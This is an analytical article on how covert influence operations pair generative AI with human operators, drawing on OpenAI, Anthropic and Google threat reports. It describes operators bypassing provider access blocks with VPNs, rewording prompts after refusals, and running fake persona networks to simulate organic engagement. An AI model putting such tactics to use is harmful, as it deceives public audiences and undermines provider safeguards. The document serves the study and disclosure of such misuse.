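# How influence operations have combined generative AI with human operators

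## Influence operations, generative models and the public record

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political movements and hired marketing firms run such operations, mostly through fake social media accounts, websites that pose as news outlets, and institutes that conceal their owners. Since 2024, AI companies have found many operators using generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, but the models have rarely replaced the people doing the work. OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), covered five operations, all of which used generated material alongside older kinds of content, such as hand-written posts and memes copied from the internet.

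### What counts as an influence operation

The deception is about who is speaking, and the content itself may be true. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one campaign of comments on X complaining that data centres raised household electricity bills. The accounts posted the comments with links to genuine news stories about the power grid, and many Americans already had the same worry. But the people behind the comments were posing as Americans. OpenAI judged that they probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

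Open propaganda differs from an influence operation in that it doesn't disguise its source. A government that argues its case on its own television channel, under its own name, is not running an influence operation, however slanted the programme. Advertisers likewise show whose product they are promoting, and they usually want to sell it. Fraud does rely on false identities, often using the same methods (an invented person, a stolen photograph, a message translated into the victim's language), but the fraudster wants the victim's money, whereas the people behind an influence operation want to change an opinion or a vote.

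In practice the categories overlap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the Russian operation "Stop News", apparently the work of a marketing company, also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. State media are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines influence operations as efforts that "typically" conceal their origin, yet its cases include people who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to prepare copy for the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and RT's viewers can easily find out whose channel it is. Anthropic justifies including these people largely on the grounds that they passed Russian claims along a chain of outlets until the claims looked independently confirmed. That is defensible, but it counts broadcasters with large existing audiences together with fake accounts that have no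 followers, and an average across the two would mean very little.

### The work before generative AI

Running an influence operation is mostly office work. One of the operators, the people who work for the operation, picks an audience and a grievance to exploit. Writers produce articles, comments and captions, and translators put them into the language of the target country. Other operators create personas, the invented identities under which the operation posts, and keep the accounts active. The operation then distributes the material through its own accounts and sites, paid advertisements, or an editor who does not know where it came from. At the end of the week or month, someone reports the results to a boss or client.

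These tactics predate chatbots. Doppelganger, which the US Treasury has linked to the Kremlin, imitated legitimate news websites to undermine support for Ukraine. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, spread pro-Beijing messages and attacked critics across many platforms and forums. Meta, the owner of Facebook, called Spamouflage the largest covert influence operation it had ever disrupted (Michigan Public, 2024). Both operations later used ChatGPT. Fake institutions are not new either. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had ties to the Internet Research Agency, which was involved in efforts to influence the 2016 US election.

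Running the accounts takes a lot of labour. The Chinese operators in the data-centre campaign used ChatGPT to edit a work report about Facebook, but little of the report's advice depends on AI. It recommends giving each persona a believable daily life through posts about lifestyle, work and current affairs. It also advises staff to have the accounts interact so that engagement looks organic, but to manage them separately and keep backups in case Facebook notices the coordination.

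Language was another bottleneck, since an operation aimed at five countries needed people who could write in all their languages. Models helped with this early on, and the operators in OpenAI's first five cases produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have unaided. Even so, the work as a whole has changed less than one might expect. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes the company's assessment that two operations it exposed that October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the workflows easier.

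### Language models and provider safeguards

A large language model is a generative model that produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict which words are likely to come next, and the resulting system can draft, translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code. It has no followers of its own, so a person, or software that a person has set up, must deliver its text to an audience.

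Most of the documented operators reached a model through its provider, the company that runs it and can see, refuse or ban its use. Provider safeguards come in four layers:

- Refusal is the model's declining to do what a user asks.
- Access limits shut out particular users or whole countries, as OpenAI does with Russia and China and Anthropic with Iran.
- Monitoring looks for patterns in an account's behaviour over time, because a single request to translate an article looks the same from a propagandist as from a student.
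- Bans close the accounts, and providers often pass identifying details to other companies when they impose them.

These layers do not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they are used. Such use leaves few traces in the public record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a large Chinese effort that used locally deployed models. OpenAI learned of it because someone associated with Chinese law enforcement also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on the effort.

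### Who discloses operations, and what they can see

Providers see operations from the inside, often early. Their records hold the operators' prompts, drafts and uploaded documents, and sometimes details the operators did not mean to reveal. Iranian users who had hidden behind VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and foreign phone numbers, for example, named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. Providers seldom see the audience. Anthropic writes that its visibility ends once an operation goes live, and OpenAI conceded in 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they have their own interests in some of them. OpenAI's June 2026 report, for instance, dealt with campaigns against AI data centres and against OpenAI itself.

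Social media platforms see roughly the opposite. Meta or X can see an account's age, which other accounts act in step with it, and how many people viewed its posts. But they receive a comment as finished text, which may not show whether a person or a model wrote it, or what the prompt was. A ban by one company also does not necessarily stop an operation on another company's service. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a probable Chinese operation that it called "Nine—emdash Line", part of the network kept posting on X, where the news site Philstar.com found it independently.

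Governments can name a sponsor with some authority, as the US Treasury did with Doppelganger, and some publish technical investigations. Academic researchers usually have only the public posts, which limits what they can conclude about AI. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared posts from 2016 and 2024 and found a shift from repetition towards more varied wording and more targeted narratives. The use of language models would explain this shift, but so might hiring better writers, and the paper states that it cannot confirm AI as the cause.

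Security firms, non-profit investigators and journalists also work from outside the AI providers, but they can trace websites, follow money and telephone people. Their leads sometimes prompt a provider to investigate. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who was producing material for a local radio station.

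Providers have reported regularly since February 2024, when OpenAI began publishing threat reports. OpenAI released its first report on influence operations that May, and Anthropic published its first case in March 2025. The latest running total available, from OpenAI in October 2025, is over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. That total includes hackers and scammers, and only two of the seven case studies published with it concerned covert influence operations.

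In 2026 OpenAI described nine more influence operations: four in February, two in June, one in August and two in October, the last two in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Anthropic published nine cases in September. Adding these figures would not give the number of organisations involved. One of Anthropic's cases covers three separate Iranian institutions, while its Central African case and OpenAI's Russian case from October both point towards the same organisation, Politology, which grew out of the influence work of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company.

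### Matching generated text to published posts

A prompt shows only that someone asked for a text. To find out whether the text was posted online, a provider's investigators search social media and the wider web for the wording the model produced for a suspect user. A long verbatim match ties the user to the account that posted the text, or at least to somebody who passed it along. The investigators can then examine the posting account, the accounts that repost it, and any publicly visible views and replies.

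Anthropic's Russian state-media cases show how the evidence varies. A post by Sputnik Africa on X matched Claude's text exactly. A post on a Moldovan Sputnik channel on Telegram, with about 2,000 views, also matched, but Anthropic found no other exact copies, only slightly different headlines at RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet. The company could not determine what share of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude, and a match on one item is little evidence about the rest.

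Each step between a model's output and its publication makes it harder to match the two. One man in Bangladesh used software to turn fabricated news written by Claude into audio and video before it went online. Anthropic found videos matching his output on several channels but could not identify the channels that had published all of it. Occasionally a mismatch helps show how content was produced. The caption on one French-language "Stop News" video contained a grammatical error that was absent from ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that the caption had been transcribed from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

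When investigators can't find matching text, they rely on how accounts behave. In late 2025, a set of X accounts falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI judged that they were likely part of a Chinese operation it had already identified, because they repeatedly amplified the operation's accounts and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, but weaker than a page of identical text.

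Outsiders can check parts of a case that prompts do not settle. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the company banned Russian ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman the institute listed as an author, who had not known it was using her name. Other listed experts had died before it was founded. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that UNICEF had denied being the institute's partner. The institute rejects the charge that it is not a legitimate think tank. These checks show that it misrepresented its connections, but not who runs it, and readers still depend on OpenAI for the claim that the accounts were Russian.

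### Operators' claims of success

Some of the richest material in providers' files comes from progress reports that operators wrote for their superiors. These reports need separate checking because the writers had good reason to exaggerate. NPR reported that the Russians whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 took credit for events they had not caused. They also said that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. A Peruvian outlet's article about one such event confirms that it took place but does not by itself establish who was behind it.

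An influence operation's dashboards are no more reliable than its memos. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build software for managing about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics. The software recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. Even if accurate, the figures would have been a poor guide to readership, because the software let its user set how many artificial views each target should receive.

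AI providers can also misjudge an operation's reach. In 2024 OpenAI gave "Stop News" a three on the Breakout Scale, a six-step rating of how far an operation's content spreads beyond its own accounts. It did so largely because the operation seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their articles without the sites' administrators knowing. OpenAI lowered the rating to two.

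## What counts as a human in the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must act or approve before the model's output has any effect. A broader definition that included anyone who set up the operation or could stop it would be less useful, because every influence operation has such people. An operator who pastes a comment from ChatGPT into a fake account is in the loop, because nobody outside the operation sees the comment until the operator posts it. An operator who starts a posting program on Monday and next checks it on Friday is out of the loop in between, even if they wrote every instruction the program follows.

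This is still a low standard. The output can't go out until a person acts, but that person need not read it closely, improve it or even know what it is for.

### Four ways to divide the work

The table sets out four arrangements, from the most hands-on to the least.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the goal | Who approves an item | Who posts it | Who handles the unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item by item: a person prompts, edits and posts | The operator or their boss | The operator | The operator | The operator, on the spot |
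| In batches: one person generates texts that others post | A boss or client | The person who made the batch, the people posting it, or both | Other staff, or supporters | The people posting, who may need to ask for instructions |
| By rule: software posts and reacts under rules that a person set | The person who commissions the rules | Nobody; a person approved only the rules | Software | Software, if a rule covers the case; otherwise a person, once they notice |
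| By the model's choice: the model decides what accounts do while people supervise | A person sets the broad aim, and the model picks the steps | The model | Software, on the model's instruction | The model at first, then a supervisor if one notices |

Approval is easiest to miss when operators work in batches. The employee who generated fifty comments may assume that the colleague posting them will check them, and the colleague may assume that someone already has. The definition still counts this as having a human in the loop because someone must paste each comment, even though that person may do nothing more than post it.

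Posting by rule and posting by the model's choice look alike from outside because no person handles the individual post, but they differ in how much a person decided beforehand. Anyone who read the rules of a rule-driven system could say which events would trigger a post. When the model chooses, a person sets an aim and the model decides whether to reply to a particular post, like it or ignore it. An influence-for-hire operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 gave the model this kind of choice. OpenAI linked that operation to the actor behind "A2Z", an earlier OpenAI case.

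The last column of the table matters because platforms lock accounts, readers ask awkward questions, news breaks, and models refuse requests. An operator working item by item sees a refusal and rewords the prompt. A program with no rule for refusals might stop or post the refusal.

Under the last two arrangements, an operation's posting is fully automated because software generates and posts content without a person acting on each item. People choose the goal in every operation, so that alone can't make one hybrid. An operation is hybrid when people also do a substantial share of the ongoing work, for instance if staff write the articles and deal with editors while software handles the comments.

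### The answer depends on the task

A person can be in the loop for some tasks in an operation and not for others, and this was true before language models existed. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes the bot networks that political operatives used between 2014 and 2016 to push opinions into trending topics. The bots posted automatically but couldn't write, so large numbers of accounts repeated the same human-written text, which often exposed the networks. Twitter changed its trending algorithm to reduce the bots' effect, and some well-resourced state propagandists moved towards more detailed personas run by people.

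With language models, a machine can write the content and a person can post it. The work can also be divided task by task. An operator may approve every article but leave likes to a program, or write the opening post and let a model answer the replies. Calling such an operation "automated" or "human-run" hides which tasks need a person to act or approve.

AI providers seldom see how text is distributed, so they often can't tell from their records whether an operator passed a batch of comments to a colleague or to a posting program.

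### What the forecasts of 2021 to 2023 expected

Researchers expected people and models to work as teams well before companies began publishing cases. In May 2021 Ben Buchanan and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced the year before but not yet opened to the public. CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation* introduced the idea of a "human-machine team", in which a person writes the prompt, then selects and edits the model's output.

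The person's contribution varied by task. GPT-3 could write many short variations on a theme such as climate-change denial with little human help. It also did reasonably well at rewriting news articles from a different viewpoint, though CSET tested this only on a small scale. CSET credited people and GPT-3 working together for the messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups and those meant to change views on Afghanistan and China. In a survey testing the China messages, for example, people had chosen which of GPT-3's texts respondents would see.

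CSET concluded that GPT-3 "will not replace all humans in disinformation operations" but would help them produce passable messages on a much larger scale. In a passage quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), CSET also imagined senior managers giving instructions to a machine "instead of overseeing teams of human content creators" and picking the most promising results.

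Goldstein and colleagues drew on a workshop of 30 experts they held in October 2021. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, favour influence-for-hire firms, and make campaigns easier to scale. They also expected varied wording to make campaigns harder to find, and thought more reliable models would let less skilled propagandists manage with less human oversight. They presented these as plausible futures, not as a forecast.

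Their argument for teams was partly about cost. Suppose an operator earns *w* an hour and can write *L<sub>h</sub>* posts in that time, or review *L<sub>r</sub>* posts that a model has written. Suppose also that a share *p* of the model's posts are usable and that each costs *c* to generate. A handwritten post costs *w/L<sub>h</sub>*. Getting one usable post from the model means generating and reviewing 1/*p* of them on average, at a cost of (*c* + *w/L<sub>r</sub>*)/*p*. When *c* is close to zero the wage cancels out, and the team is cheaper if

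*L<sub>r</sub>/L<sub>h</sub>* > 1/*p*.

If one generated post in five is usable, the team saves money once a person can review more than five in the time it takes to write one.

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used reports of Russian pay and workloads to estimate how much language models could save operators. A social media post written by a person cost an estimated 44 cents on average, whereas generating one with a model cost 2.4 cents at most. A model whose output was usable about a quarter of the time would save money, and a highly reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70%. Most of the remaining cost would be the wages of the person reviewing the output.

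That gives an operation a reason to make the review shallow. Musser defined a human-machine team as one in which a person approves each output before posting, perhaps after a light edit, and noted that reviewers could either edit carefully or make quick yes-or-no decisions. One Russian employer, Cyber Front Z, expected 20 to 25 comments an hour from its staff. If reviewing is about four times as fast as writing, a ratio Musser derived from a study of programmers using AI suggestions, a reviewer would have about 35 to 40 seconds per comment, including prompting. Musser thought most campaigns would still keep the reviewer, except where they aimed only to distract and the quality of a single post hardly mattered.

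The general expectation that humans and AI would work as a team has held up well. In October 2025 OpenAI found that malicious users were adding AI to their existing tools more than they were building new workflows around it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), although that finding also covered hackers and scammers. The expectation that managers would have no writers under them has held up less well. In several of OpenAI's Chinese and Russian cases, staff still answered to superiors and wrote them reports. Even the expectation of teamwork should be treated with some caution, because "team" is loose enough to fit most outcomes and AI providers' cases largely miss the use of open-weight models.

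### Manual, semi-automated and fully automated modes

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) sorts these operations into three modes. In manual use, people direct all the generation and use the model as an aid. Semi-automated systems generate text within fixed limits while people oversee strategy and review the output. Fully automated systems combine generation, adaptation and response in a continuous loop.

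Manual use corresponds to working item by item, and batch production is mostly semi-automated. The continuous loop comes closest to letting the model choose. A program that posts under fixed rules fits the scheme poorly because, unlike in a semi-automated system, nobody reviews its output, yet it may not adapt to anything either. The scheme also doesn't specify who does the posting, which is how batch work and rule-driven software differ.

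Olejnik expects operations to become autonomous in stages. In the "operator-in-the-loop" stage, which was current in 2025, people approve content and bots carry out scripts. Bounded delegation to software would come next, then full autonomy. This is plausible as a broad trend, but it treats autonomy as a single scale, when writing and posting can be automated separately. The bot networks of 2014 had automated their posting years before anyone could automate the writing, and an operation today can use AI to write posts that people then publish by hand.

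### Real supporters with machine-written posts

In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) use "cyborg propaganda" to mean the coordinated spread of machine-written versions of a message through many real people's accounts. For example, an app might send five thousand supporters of a cause a caption each, written by a model to suit their background and tone, which they post under their own names. The paper classifies campaigns by whether the identities are real or fake and whether people or machines write the words. Troll farms combine fake identities with human writing, botnets combine fake identities with automated text, and grassroots campaigners use their real names and their own words. Cyborg propaganda combines real names with machine-written words.

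The word "cyborg" has an older meaning in this field: an account that switches between manual and automated posting. Kunst and colleagues use the word differently, because the supporters they describe need not automate anything. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which Kunst co-wrote, also distinguishes cyborg propaganda from "AI swarms", in which artificial accounts maintain ordinary-looking identities over time.

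There is limited evidence that influence operations have volunteers post AI-generated content from their own accounts. Act.IL, an app that organised volunteers to amplify political messages, closed in 2022. The closest current example is LogiVote, which generates a different comment for each user to post from their own account. Kunst and colleagues cite investigative reporting that it has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also rely on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm. Their summary of the documents describes a system that profiles political targets and generates content at scale, but it does not show volunteers lending their accounts. For other products they had only marketing material, which they treat as a record of what the sellers say the software can do.

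By the definition above, these supporters are in the loop, because each caption waits for its owner to post it. Kunst and colleagues consider two views of how much that matters. One is that the supporter now merely approves and passes on someone else's words to get them past a filter. The other is that supporters who can read and change a draft are co-authors, and that the help is most valuable to people who hold an opinion but struggle to put it persuasively. They would accept the second view only if small groups could use such tools on equal terms with rich ones, users could see who was behind a request and substantially rewrite the text, and the organiser had to disclose its role. They argue that the commercial products fail on all four counts. This is a judgement about the products' design, and figures on how often users edit their captions would test it better.

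Whether the campaign is also an influence operation depends on whether the organiser hides. A party that openly asks its members to post its captions is campaigning, even if a model wrote them. If a hidden client runs the same app, the campaign is an influence operation, even though every account belongs to a real person with a sincere opinion. Meta removes such networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Its 2018 definition of that term could cover this case, since it included people who mislead others about "what they're doing". Kunst and colleagues cite later research showing that Meta has since narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors", which may exclude real supporters.

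### Staff who do not know, and supervisors who only read summaries

A person can be in the loop without knowing who runs the operation. A freelancer who edits a model's draft for a front organisation, an outlet or institute that an operation secretly runs, is in the loop if the draft cannot be published without them, even if they know nothing of the operation's goal. According to Antoniuk, the local researchers whom Russians hired for a sham institute in Latin America mostly wrote their pieces themselves. Those who did had no model output to approve, so they were part of the operation's human labour but not in the loop, which was elsewhere in the operation.

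Such people are also unreliable for operators. Goldstein and colleagues recall that freelance journalists hired by an earlier Russian operation began to look into the outlets they were writing for, and the operation came to light. The researchers suggested that language models would make this risk unnecessary. In the Latin American case, which became public in October 2026, Russian operators were still taking it.

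A supervisor who reads a summary every evening is out of the loop if the software posts throughout the day without waiting for approval, however carefully they read. If the software stops each night until the supervisor approves the next day's plan, they are in the loop for the plan but not for the posts made under it. In either case, they can close an account or change tomorrow's instructions, but only after the audience has seen today's posts.

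## Writing comments and posts in bulk

In the published cases, operators have used language models most often to write short comments for fake accounts. Four of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 did this, and so did both of the Chinese groups that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure used invented journalists and also posted comments in bulk.

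In the usual process, someone picks a topic and a position to take on it, often by choosing a news story to react to. An operator describes the task to the model in their own language and asks for a number of comments in the audience's language, sometimes specifying a length and an informal tone. The model returns the comments in one batch, and the operator, a colleague or a supplier posts them from different accounts, so that the output of one prompt looks like several people agreeing independently. Someone may also have to tell a manager how many comments were posted that day.

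Working in batches also avoids the repetition that used to expose bot networks. A model can write seven versions of an argument with almost no more effort than one, even in a language that nobody on the team speaks.

Whether a person is in the loop depends on how the comments get from the operator's screen to the accounts, and in several of the cases below it is unclear who or what posted them.

### The five operations of May 2024

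OpenAI broke up these five operations over about three months. Two were Russian, and the others came from China, Iran and Israel.

| Operation | What the models wrote | Where it appeared | Other help from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (Russia) | Short political comments in Russian and English | Telegram | Debugging code for a Telegram bot |
| Doppelganger (Russia) | Comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish; headlines; Facebook posts based on news articles | X, the meme site 9GAG and websites linked to the operation | Translating and editing articles in English and French |
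| Spamouflage (China) | Texts in languages including Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean | Platforms including X, Medium and Blogspot | Researching social media activity; debugging code for databases and websites |
| International Union of Virtual Media (Iran) | Long articles, headlines and website tags | A website linked to the operation | Translating articles |
| Zero Zeno (Israel) | Articles and comments | Instagram, Facebook, X and websites linked to the operation | Inventing personas and their biographies |

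Zero Zeno was OpenAI's nickname for the activity of Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. According to NPR's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, the people behind its fake accounts posed as African Americans and Jewish students, among others. They aimed posts about the Gaza war at Americans, Canadians and Israelis. Meta, which had found the same network on its own platforms, banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

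None of the five operations relied on AI alone. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told NPR that the operators still used human writing alongside AI output, "mixing the two". He thought the models helped with volume and translation but not with distribution, which was the main difficulty. An operation still had to build or buy a credible way of putting its comments in front of people.

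Operators used some of the generated text to simulate an audience. OpenAI found them generating replies to their own posts, and some posts from Spamouflage accounts received replies only from other Spamouflage accounts. This became a standard use of batch comments, presumably because it is easy when the operation already controls the post and no moderator or hostile reader can interfere.

Some operators evidently did little to check the model's output before publishing it, since they posted its refusal messages on social media and on their own websites. A person may still have pasted those messages in by hand.

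Bad Grammar's operators used OpenAI's models both to write comments and to debug a program that posted automatically on Telegram. If the program posted the comments as the models produced them, people chose the subject and wrote the prompts but did not approve individual comments. Bad Grammar, one of the earliest published cases, would then have been more automated than some of the cases that came two years later.

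### Spanish comments from Pakistan

In 2025 Argentine authorities arrested Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom press reports described as a cult leader. OpenAI reported in February 2026 on a campaign that followed in his defence, which it named "Trolling Stone". The ChatGPT users behind it were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with others probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, who was connected to a for-hire operation, wrote prompts in English, while the rest wrote mainly in Russian. ChatGPT produced the pro-Rudnev material in Argentine Spanish.

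The operation began by registering a set of Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets on 14 and 15 October 2025. Its users generated general news articles of three or four paragraphs to fill them. One Page, "El Horizonte", gave an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook's transparency settings listed its administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The general news was unrelated to Rudnev, the prisoner the Pages focused on, and was probably meant to make them look like real outlets before anyone noticed that focus.

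For articles about Rudnev, operators instead had ChatGPT translate Russian texts into Argentine Spanish, then published them on the Pages and on Facebook, YouTube and Medium accounts devoted to his case. A few also appeared on Argentine news sites. Other ChatGPT users in the network generated comments, which a range of accounts posted under the articles. Sometimes two comments on the same post came from different ChatGPT users. The result would have looked like a news story with supportive comments from independent readers.

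The main exception was a campaign against the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru" in June. Operators generated comments accusing the magazine of failing in its journalistic duties, and the operation's accounts posted them under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music. One comment, under a picture of the musician Santiago Motorizado, got the reply "eh????". Some comments cited a web article that supposedly refuted the magazine's story. The article carried the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking ChatGPT user in the network had edited it the day before it came out.

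People still did much of this work themselves. They decided whom to defend and whom to attack, set up the Pages, ran the accounts, and timed the article so that the comments could refer to it. They also did some light editing, and at least once somebody removed the em-dashes from ChatGPT's text before publication, apparently because readers associate them with AI.

They also managed the work conventionally. The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help carrying out instructions they had received, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate a second set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the Pakistani operator. These covered the expected number of posts and how to make the fake accounts look convincing. The operation's members thus used ChatGPT to translate messages to each other as well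 as to their audience.

At the hourly pace that Cyber Front Z expected of its staff, one person without AI could write enough in an eight-hour day to supply eight accounts with twenty posts each. But that person would have to write in Argentine Spanish, and the operator in Pakistan was prompting in English. In this case, the model's ability to write Spanish was probably more useful than its speed.

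Relying on a model to write Spanish also limits what review could achieve, because an operator who needs that help is poorly equipped to judge whether the Spanish sounds right. Users in Uruguay or Argentina may have been able to judge it, but nothing published indicates that they checked their colleagues' comments. Some users left part of the checking to the model by asking it to write content that would meet Meta's guidelines.

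### Rybar's supply of comments

Rybar, which means "fisherman" in Russian, is a pro-Russian network with a large following on Telegram and other platforms. It publishes a great deal under its own name. OpenAI found a group of ChatGPT users, at least some of them probably in Russia, who were writing for Rybar and other accounts. OpenAI called the operation "Fish Food".

The users typically prompted in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of the text appeared on Rybar's main Telegram channel, its website and its branded X account. One user also made promotional videos for the brand with Sora, OpenAI's video model. Audiences could see that this material came from Rybar, so this part of the work is closer to ordinary propaganda than to an influence operation.

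The main user generated English comments for the concealed part of the operation. OpenAI found exact copies of many of them on X and Telegram, posted by accounts that declared no connection to Rybar and seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. In one case the user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts, whose audiences varied greatly in size.

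Two batches of comments on Telegram suggest what the technique is for. In August 2025 the user gave ChatGPT an article accusing Germany of building a network of influence in Moldova and asked for a set of comments about it. The article came from REST Media, an outlet that independent researchers have linked to Rybar. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article. In the other batch, four channels each posted a generated comment, with the second channel quoting the first and the fourth quoting the third. The channels would have appeared to readers to be following one another's commentary, although a single prompt had produced all four comments.

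OpenAI could not establish how the comments reached these accounts. The same operators or a supplier may have run the accounts, or the owners may have been sympathisers who accepted ready-made copy. The accounts sometimes posted text that had not come from OpenAI's models. The main user also used ChatGPT to translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts and providing "a network of amplifiers". The list is consistent with operators or suppliers doing the posting, but a list of services for sale is weak evidence of who posted a particular comment.

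The exact matches show that whoever posted those comments hadn't changed the wording, so any review consisted only of accepting or rejecting each one. Somebody may have rejected the seventh tweet, or it may have been posted somewhere the investigators did not find. The person shaped the text almost entirely through the prompt, by picking the article and the angle, while ChatGPT supplied the English and enough variation for several accounts to use.

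The model was less important to making this operation possible than it was for Trolling Stone, because Rybar already had writers, a brand and readers. With ChatGPT, one Russian-speaking user could supply material for a set of apparently unrelated English-language accounts, which could then send their followers to a Rybar-linked outlet without mentioning Rybar.

### Two Chinese operations

Both groups of users in OpenAI's June 2026 report wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to get around the company's block on access from China. Their routines were similar, though they seem to have had different employers.

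OpenAI called the campaign about electricity bills "Data Center Bandwagon". It was probably the work of a private company serving provincial governments. The staff behind it often started from a genuine news story, in one case a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the rising auction prices, and for comments blaming the rise on data centres and AI and arguing that ordinary households would end up paying.

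The model turned the obscure subject of a capacity auction into something that an annoyed American might plausibly post. It also added captions to generic pictures of the electricity market. The human operators did not always choose well, and their hashtags included #datacentersuccess, which did not suit a campaign against data centres.

The same staff also aimed comments and messages at Chinese people living abroad. They asked for comments insulting the dissident Li Ying, although the model refused to write the inflammatory or personal attacks, and they tried to harass several other Chinese commentators. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. Under these identities, they had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, urging that a former Chinese police officer living in America speak about the failures of US policy.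 OpenAI thought this tactic was new. Instead of posting the criticism themselves, the fake immigrants were trying to get a real person with his own audience to make it.

The staff used ChatGPT for a lot of clerical work. It pulled usernames out of text, added the X or YouTube address in front of them, stripped out hyperlinks and arranged data for worksheets. These small jobs involve no persuasive writing, but an operation with many accounts has to do them constantly. A study that looked only at published posts would miss this use of AI.

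The staff also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. It isn't clear whether they ran it. If they did, software may have handled some of the account work that people did in the other cases, while staff continued to choose the stories and invent the personas. The division of work between people and software in Data Center Bandwagon, a hybrid operation, could therefore have shifted without any visible change in the comments.

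Users in the second group, "Tech and Tariffs", often asked for a specific number of comments, each within a short character limit and in a colloquial tone. The most distinctive English comments drew on disputes over tariffs, rare earths, AI and 5G to accuse the United States of seeking technological dominance. The users also requested comments in Italian, Japanese and, for readers in Taiwan, Traditional Chinese. In Chinese, they generated large batches that favoured the Chinese government, attacked the United States and Israel, spread antisemitic claims and harassed dissidents.

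They also ordered political cartoons, specifying that they show President Trump but not Xi Jinping or any imagery of China. Leaving China out would help hide the cartoons' origin, though staff may simply have been nervous about having a cartoon of Xi in their files. Either way, a person set a political limit that the model would not have known to apply.

One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users' other requests were about protests, petitioners and incidents involving the police, and used language typical of China's public security system. OpenAI could not identify the institution they worked for. If its assessments of both groups are right, a commercial contractor and people close to the security services used much the same method, which suggests that it needs no special expertise.

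It is a little surprising that either group used ChatGPT, because the Chinese law enforcement effort that OpenAI had described in February relied on locally deployed Chinese models. OpenAI could not explain why these operators chose an American model to criticise American AI. Other teams may well be producing similar comments with open-weight models, where no provider would see the prompts.

### Google's findings on Gemini

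Google's evidence matches OpenAI's on what operators ask AI for, but shows less about what happened to the results. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that influence operators used AI for ordinary productivity tasks such as research, writing and localisation (adapting material to a particular country and language). They also sought help with code and with articles, images and other assets. Google had not found the resulting content in public, and judged that none of these attempts had given the operations a breakthrough capability.

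A request for generated comments is weaker evidence than a matched post, because the operator may dislike the results and write something else. Google did not find the content, but operators may still have used it, since they can edit a text, translate it again or put it somewhere that investigators cannot search. Operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and other propaganda for printed posters as well as for online platforms, and the posters would be particularly hard to trace.

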